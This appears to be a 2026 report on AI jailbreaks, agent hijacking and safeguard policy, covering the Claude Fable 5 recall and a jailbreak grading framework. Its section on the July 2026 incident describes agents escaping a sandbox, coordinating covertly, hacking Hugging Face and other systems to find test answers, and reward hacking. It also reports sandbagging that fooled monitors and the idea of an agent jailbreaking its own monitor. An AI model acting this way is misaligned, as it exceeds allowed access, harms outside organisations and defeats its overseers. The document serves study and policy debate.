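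The results fit the idea that effort matters more than capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key computer security benchmark, but Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, gives its rate for hidden instructions as 64.7 per cent. Google went from last place in the earlier competition to first here, with Anthropic's models close behind. The tests were different and Google's models had become more capable in the meantime, so that change is weaker evidence, but it shows that a company with a poor record can improve.

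Safeguards outside the model also matter for agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* gives a sense of how much agents depend on them. It also found that developers differ widely in how much they publish about the risk of hijacking. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

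Hijacking combines misuse and misalignment, because a stranger's instructions make the agent do what neither its user nor its developer wanted. It is also the clearest example of a chatbot weakness that carries over to a more capable system. Text that once made a chatbot give a rude reply can now make an agent move money or add a back door to a program.

### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. The research model was responsible for much of the activity. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models'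 actual abilities.

The agents began messaging each other through an internal software system and eventually got out of the sandbox. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and reached a database that held the solutions to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later, but didn't know who the intruder was when it disclosed the attack on 16 July.

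OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents also got into systems belonging to customers of other companies.

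Outsiders have checked part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could check how the agents behaved that week but not how the company handled the warning in June.

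According to the published accounts, no jailbreak was involved. OpenAI itself had reduced the models' refusals and wanted them to hack, but only inside the test. The models went outside the test because they were looking for the answers.

Stronger refusals might have stopped them, since a model that won't write attack code can't easily break into a company. But such a model would have failed the test, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals. Refusal training mainly teaches a model to recognise requests it shouldn't fulfil, and this request was legitimate. The agents needed to respect a limit on which computers they could attack, and the sandbox needed to contain them if they didn't. The remedies OpenAI lists are accordingly aligning and controlling agents, monitoring them, improving security, and slowing the growth of capabilities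 if those measures can't keep up.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks that month. The two results aren't fully comparable, because FAR.AI tested the public service with its safeguards on. Even so, the model's resistance to jailbreaks gave no reason to expect the break-in.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Here too, making the models better at refusing users' requests wouldn't have fixed the developer's faulty test set-up. If a model is instructed to attack practice targets but can accidentally reach real ones, it may not distinguish between them. That would be a dangerous mistake, but less worrying than a model knowingly leaving the test to look for the answers.

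### What the failures have in common

Many jailbreaks work because models don't apply their refusal training broadly enough, but in an incident at OpenAI, models seem to have generalized bad behavior from training too broadly. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the company's finding that four patterns of misalignment contributed to the incident, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's report also found that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. An August study by Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

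In each case, the developer didn't know what the model had learned in training until it encountered a new situation. MIRI and others who hold the control version of the argument are right on this point, and jailbreaks are fair evidence for it.

These failures differ in whose goal the model pursues. A jailbroken chatbot does what its user wants, and a hijacked agent does what a third party wants, while the agents at OpenAI pursued a high score in a way that nobody wanted.

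Jailbreaks also differ from reward hacking in how they arise. People find most jailbreaks by searching for them, sometimes over thousands of attempts, while reward hacking occurs in ordinary work. In Gray Swan's tests, the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer can find a fault that common by watching the model work, but the faults that jailbreakers exploit may not appear until somebody looks for them.

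The tracker's home page gives both jailbreak and cheating results for three recent models, so readers can roughly check whether one kind of failure predicts the other.

| Model | Chemical weapons: jailbreak succeeds in one attempt | Biological weapons: jailbreak succeeds in one attempt | Agent cheats on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
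| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but three models from two companies are far too few to establish a pattern. The most likely explanation is that a company that works hard on one problem also works hard on the other. In that case, a poor jailbreak score is a reason to be suspicious of the developer in general, but fixing the jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily improve the agents' behavior.

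The weaknesses that allow jailbreaks could also lead directly to misalignment. Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models and to score their work during training. If a monitor has weaknesses like KataGo's, a capable agent might find them while looking for an easier way to get a high score, much as Wang and colleagues' program found the flaw in KataGo. The agent would then have jailbroken its own monitor without a human attacker. This is speculative, but it gives developers a reason to care about robustness even if all their users are trustworthy.

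### The 2022 warning after four years

Scott Alexander correctly predicted in his essay that jailbreaks would remain a problem. Developers have had four years, a great deal of money and strong commercial reasons to stop them, but AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

He was too optimistic about how soon ordinary users would become unable to jailbreak chatbots. By about 2025 his forecast was roughly true of the best-guarded subjects on the best-guarded models. But in July 2026 Grok was still easy to jailbreak, and some people had got detailed answers about poisons from ChatGPT without much skill.

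He was too pessimistic about technique, or at least his informants were. Constitutional classifiers and reasoning models came later, so anyone who assumed that the defences of 2022 would remain the best available would have made a poor forecast.

He worried more about the point at which a single failure could be disastrous. Jailbreaks have contributed to espionage, but no publicly known case has led to mass casualties, so the sceptics have been right about this so far. Part of his fear was that an AI might become clever enough to behave well only while somebody was watching. AISI reported in December 2025 that some models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, and could do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not caught a model doing this without being told to.

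Alexander wrote in his essay's title that the leading companies could not control their AIs, and the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was stronger evidence for this than any jailbreak had been. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The essay's story of DAN, taken alone, would have led readers to expect the trouble to start with a malicious user, but OpenAI's agents didn't need one. Alexander's other example was closer. Redwood's researchers had penalised thousands of violent passages without ever being sure what their model had learned, and OpenAI was similarly unsure about agents that could break into other companies.

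## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and how jailbreaks are graded

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

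### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the date several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. The complaint was surprising because Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

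The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. The order came a little after 5 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

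On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before its recall, returned on 1 July after 19 days off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, to a short list of known users, so officials may have cared more about who had a model than about how strong its safeguards were.

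### The government's reasons

The order didn't explain the threat. The fullest public account from the government's side is a post on X by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He also said it was hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

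A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. An official added that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Any future model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first.

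Two other concerns may have contributed. The security news site CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

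Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied any connection. If the dispute did influence the order, the case is a poor guide to how the government would treat a jailbreak of another company's model.

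### Anthropic's account

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic. Even Katie Moussouris, the main outside expert, got Amazon's research paper from Anthropic, which had asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outsider who has read Amazon's paper. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

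According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris adds that some of the flaws were already public and that the researchers had planted the others. She doesn't consider the behaviour a jailbreak, because defenders ask for the same help every day.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

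Amazon's researchers demonstrated the technique on flaws that many models can find. That is good evidence that the demonstration did little harm, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because an attacker could have tried it on harder flaws. The best test would be to try it on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test.

Anthropic also describes everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. That is a generous description of the exploit demonstration, since Anthropic's own July list of cyber uses puts writing exploits in the high-risk group it aims to block. Moussouris would say that a defender needs some exploit code to check that a fix works. The same code can be both routine defensive work and high-risk, because a program that tests whether a flaw is still open has to do much of what an attack does.

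About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic disagrees, saying Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. Moussouris also signed the letter, but she says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of how useful defenders found the model than of how serious the jailbreak was.

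### A fix with a price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware confirms that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is true of the old ones, the government's own testers thought more highly of Fable 5's original protection than did the officials who ordered it off the market. An independent test also suggests that the model is well protected. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July.

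Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. If the 99 per cent figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, but Anthropic more or less concedes her point about defence. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In July, after the model had returned, Moussouris argued on Luta Security's site that models limited in this way are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. This is hard to accept for ransomware but easier to accept for bug fixing.

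The fix may not have protected anyone. When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. So if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the fix didn't deprive them of anything useful. It would matter only if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and that possibility was the best reason to worry about the jailbreak.

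### How bad is bad enough?

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how to judge whether a jailbreak was serious enough to withdraw a model. Officials looked mainly at what Mythos 5 could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had actually obtained from Fable 5.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably true if any jailbreak, however narrow, justifies a recall, since Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. But the rule that officials described to Axios covered only models at the level of Mythos or above, and in June there were very few of those. Every leading developer is trying to reach that level, though. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it expected that some universal jailbreaks for the model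 probably existed, so a strict version of the rule would have kept Astra off the market too.

The main views on jailbreaks lead to different thresholds for withdrawing a model. People who see jailbreaks as a warning have reason to act early, because the next failure may be the serious one, and they would want the developer to prove that the damage is small. A sceptic who reasons from marginal risk would leave Fable 5 on sale as long as other models can do what the jailbreak unlocked. Anyone who relies on layered defences expects narrow jailbreaks to keep appearing and would withdraw a model only for a broad one that monitoring and patching can't contain. Moussouris is closer to those who look for protection outside the model. She expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, so she thinks the controls harmed defenders without hindering attackers.

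A rough way to compare these positions is to let *r* be the harm that the jailbreak adds each day, beyond what attackers could do with other tools, and *c* the daily harm from taking the model away. Withdrawing the model makes sense if

*r* > *c*.

If both numbers stay constant, the time needed for a fix doesn't matter, because a slower fix means more days of each. It does matter if *r* is growing, as it may once a jailbreak spreads online. Given the facts as Anthropic described them, *r* was close to zero, but given Sacks's version, even a small chance of a major attack could make it very large.

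As for *c*, a recall takes the model away from defenders and everyone else who uses it. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pointed out the less visible harm that AI companies may tell the government less if candour can get a product banned.

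There was also an option between full access and none. At launch, Anthropic sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model while it worked on a better classifier. Doing the same with computer security questions for two weeks would have annoyed programmers, but hospitals could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. The export order ruled this out because it restricted who could use the model rather than which subjects they could use it for.

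Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it promised to give designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks. Those promises should make a repeat of that Friday less likely, but they don't set a threshold.

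### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when it announced Fable 5's return and published a draft in July. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar to Anthropic's draft.

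Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate the severity of flaws in programs. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in CVSS and two newer systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond to it. Severity, likelihood and response are separate matters, and the Forum's framework deals mainly with severity and likelihood.

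According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, graders score a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | Zero points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer | About as much as the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
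| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Graders add the scores to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling on the result. The floor keeps a devastating technique that is narrow and hard to use (3 + 0 + 0 + 0) from being rated the same as a weak one that scores a single point on three criteria. The ceiling limits the rating of jailbreaks that add little, however easy they are to use. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may be easy to use, but criminals already sell that service.

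A zero doesn't mean that a jailbreak is harmless. The Forum expects developers to deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

The top score for scope is easier to reach than its position suggests. A technique earns three points if it works for just two unrelated kinds of attack, whereas FAR.AI's tests called a jailbreak universal only if it worked on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. The scale for capability gain is also slightly odd, because graders compare the jailbroken model with tools available elsewhere to give a zero, but with the same model without safeguards to give a three. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a mediocre model could therefore qualify for both scores. A top score of three would make sense only if graders gave such a jailbreak a zero.

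The framework covers only cyber misuse, so it would not grade a jailbreak that helped someone grow a pathogen. The Forum has asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Grading Amazon's finding

Here is how the Amazon finding might score. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the Forum.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On Sacks's account |
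|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 10 |

The last two criteria have the same scores in both columns because the two sides don't disagree about them. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts out of the model's answers, so the deployment score is low. Discovery gets three points because the press described the technique within days.

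Anthropic's column gets the lowest rating regardless of the other criteria, because in it the jailbreak gives the attacker no advantage. Sacks's column would probably be rated high or critical. So the framework would have narrowed the argument in June, though not ended it. The remaining question would have been whether the technique unlocked anything that other models couldn't do. A government tester could have checked that in a few days by trying the technique on hard, unpublished flaws.

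The framework would work much less well if developers did the grading alone. One criterion can cap the whole rating, and a developer whose product is at risk has an incentive to score that criterion zero. Anthropic's comparison has a similar weakness, because the company chose the models and ran the comparison itself while its own product was off the market. The result is still plausible, partly because about 100 professionals said much the same about rival models.

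### A jailbreak nobody else has seen

In July 2026 a red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Such claims are plausible, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI couldn't break, to help with cyberattacks.

Pliny's claim doesn't give graders enough information to score his jailbreak reliably. If the jailbreak is as universal as he says, it gets three points for scope. Its capability gain could be anything from zero to three, because a jailbreak can work on every request and still make the answers worse. Ease of deployment is also a guess. Discovery would probably score low while he keeps the method to himself, since Anthropic's July draft gives zero points to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. If he posted the method, that score would go from zero to three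 overnight, even though the jailbreak and the model would be the same. A grade can therefore go out of date quickly, and a low grade offers a developer little reassurance if it depends only on someone keeping the method secret.

If developers withdrew models over unproven jailbreak claims, anyone with a social media account could get a competitor's product taken off the market. But if they ignored a claim until the person making it published the method, the vulnerability would stay unfixed in the meantime, and publication would make the method available to everyone at once.

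An independent tester could get round this by writing new harmful requests, having Pliny run them, and judging the answers. That would establish scope and capability gain without Pliny revealing his method to the tester. The developer might still learn the method, since the attempts would pass through its servers, and Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Red-teamers have less reason to withhold information if they trust the reporting channel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers should make it much easier for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

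### What a grade leaves out

Graders score one technique at a time, but an attacker can use several. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and the attacker has a different narrow jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak scores zero for scope, but together they cover the whole attack. Anthropic's July draft lets graders raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with other known jailbreaks makes it materially worse. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari describes a similar rule in the Forum's version.

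Even that rule would cover only jailbreaks the developer knows about. An attacker who can find a new narrow jailbreak in an hour needs about five hours for his five steps, and it hardly matters to him whether the developer has fixed last week's. The rate at which people can find new jailbreaks may therefore be a better measure of a model's safety than the worst grade given to any known jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also consider limited jailbreaks dangerous when they target high-risk subjects, and give the one that led to Fable 5's recall as their example.

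The severity of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is used. A developer can grade the technique, but a hospital that uses the model knows more about what the model can reach on the hospital's network.

Capability gain is measured against what existing tools offer, so as those tools improve, a jailbreak that would have scored three points in 2026 may score none in 2028. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing Fable 5 leaves Kimi K2.7 available. But like any comparison with rival models, it hides a gradual rise in what attackers can do.

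Weak safeguards at one company could also lower the grades given to jailbreaks of other companies' models. If the "existing tools" include a rival's model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, then a jailbreak of a better-guarded model with the same abilities counts as no gain. Two companies could each point to the other's product and both score zero. The Forum could reduce the problem by publishing a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the end of 2025. That score wouldn't help decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it would rise as models became more capable.

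## Whether defences can be built before they are needed

Anthropic had a classifier ready against Amazon's jailbreak in less than three weeks. It could move that fast because it was retraining a system it had been developing for a long time, and a company starting from nothing would have needed much longer. An October 2024 entry in the public history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the layers of defence its teams were already building: vetted access, real-time classifiers, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

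### Reasons to start early

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they might be required. It also expected to make mistakes at first and wanted to start finding them.

Developers learn most about a safeguard's faults when people attack it. Before the launch, Anthropic used its new classifiers to guard an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and paid outsiders to attack them. These and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic worked out how to fix the flaws. Anthropic had judged that Sonnet was far from dangerous, so the flaws were unlikely to cause serious harm.

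FAR.AI found further faults after the launch. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5, and said it had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks. By July 2026 the two companies' newest models withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. If Anthropic had waited until Fable 5 to deploy its first classifier, attackers would have had their early successes against a much more dangerous model.

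Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar case for society as a whole in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land has to be watched because soil naturally contains a little uranium. She argues that trying to keep such an ability from terrorists forever would be oppressive and ineffective.

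Toner would rather make good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and modest delays in releasing open models make it end later. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

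Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). By adaptation they mean reducing the harm an AI ability causes at a given level of spread. They think controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. The buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She also leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

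### The sum

The argument for starting early comes down to a subtraction:

unprotected period = time to build the defence − warning time.

If the answer is negative, the defence is ready in time and the unprotected period is zero.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of work. It counts from May 2025, when Anthropic deployed classifiers with Opus 4, and July 2025, when OpenAI put layered defences around ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had about seven months of warning between its first High model in computer security, in February 2026, and its first Critical one, on 1 September. If a defence against Critical abilities takes 12 months to build, whether it is ready in time depends heavily on when the work starts.

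| Work starts | Warning time | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, with OpenAI's layered defences for ChatGPT Agent | At least 13 months | None |
| February 2026, with the first High model | About 7 months | About 5 months |
| 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical | Less than 1 month | More than 11 months |

OpenAI was closest to the first row, although its early work was mainly on biology and some of it wouldn't have helped with computer security. A company that waited for each threshold before starting on the next set of defences would have been late.

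These figures are only a rough guide. Twelve months is about how long two pioneers took to withstand FAR.AI's fixed attacks. A company that copies their published methods might be quicker, but stopping an expert who adapts their attacks would take longer, if it is possible at all. The seven months come from one company's ratings of its own models in one field.

A developer can also shorten the unprotected period by holding a model back. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A company can always eliminate the period for its own model by delaying long enough, but the public is still exposed if a competitor releases a similar model without good safeguards, or when open-weight models catch up a few months later.

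The warning time is hard to measure because it is often unclear when a model has become dangerous. In a post about its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory trials are more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company could therefore use up much of its warning time working out whether its model is dangerous.

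### Reasons to wait

A defence built for today's models may not suit later ones. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, people mostly used language models as chatbots. The policy described the safeguards for the next level of ability in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, because Anthropic couldn't tell what models several generations away would need. That was sensible, since a detailed plan from 2023 would have included little about agents that run code and use other people's computers.

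OpenAI's figures also suggest that old safeguards need replacing. On a set of computer-security jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests, while Astra, which had newer training, refused 91.5 per cent. If OpenAI had reused Sol's refusal training, Astra might have failed to refuse about 41 per cent of these requests instead of 8.5 per cent, leaving far more for the classifiers to catch.

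The general design has lasted better. The layers of defence around Fable 5 are recognisably the ones Anthropic described in October 2024. The company also kept a working process for finding and fixing jailbreaks. In one method, a language model writes many variations on a new jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. This works better against similar attacks than unfamiliar ones. So a company that starts early probably won't have a finished defence when it needs one, but it will have people who know how to build it.

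Early safeguards also inconvenience users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and warn that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. The tradeoff is worst while a model is too weak to help with anything very dangerous, because blocking a request then prevents hardly any harm but still frustrates the person who made it.

Anthropic limited this burden by making the protections for Opus 4 narrow. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic didn't try to stop people from looking up single, commonly available facts. OpenAI's protections for Astra are much more intrusive. The company warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to computer security, especially if an agent ran for a long time.

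A precautionary limit can also outlast the original reason for it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the new protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. By February 2026, its policy promised to maintain or improve them. The change was justified because Anthropic's models had become more capable, but users can probably expect provisional restrictions to stay.

Finally, a company with good safeguards on its public products can become complacent and fail to check whether the model is running elsewhere without them. Based on tests it ran after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July 2026 would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI had built the defence before it needed it, but ran the agents without it.

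These objections are good reasons to keep early safeguards narrow and keep revising them, but weaker reasons to delay building them, because a company that waits will have to learn the same lessons with a more dangerous model.

### Opus 4 and the first real test

In September 2023 companies began to publish policies linking their safeguards to what their models could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and that four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published theirs.

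Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first policy of its kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

Anthropic applied this policy to Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people who have basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold not to need stronger protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it applied them.

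The defence therefore came before the capability or at the same time. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear sign that chatbots helped novices through the whole process, which makes "before" more likely. But FAR.AI found vulnerabilities that show Anthropic's first version was far from secure.

Anthropic had also loosened some of its rules. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from its standard for preventing theft of the model's weights. Previously it had excluded only some who worked for a foreign state. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the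 same month it had to meet it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a harsher view.

### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology in July 2025, when it began treating its models as High capability and deployed the layered defences around ChatGPT Agent. By OpenAI's dating, the defences and the capability arrived at the same time, but some ChatGPT users still got detailed advice on poisons.

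The record for Astra differs between its public release and what happened inside the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that evaluations over the previous few days had shown large gains, and that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI then imposed stricter controls on the model, paused internal work that didn't yet meet them, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training.

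So inside OpenAI, some of the protection came after the capability. The delay was probably more dangerous there, since the Hugging Face break-in had begun in an internal test only a month earlier. After that incident, OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, so some of the work had already been done by August.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with stronger protections in place from the start. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes these protections to the model having met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the release that OpenAI planned to loosen the limits on its most advanced features so that more people could use them for defensive work.

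OpenAI also tried to show that Astra was less likely to repeat the break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a big improvement on a known problem. But OpenAI designed the test after seeing what went wrong in July, so the result is weaker evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

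### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic originally pledged to wait as long as necessary for defences, which should have kept the unprotected period for its own models at zero. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that guarantee.

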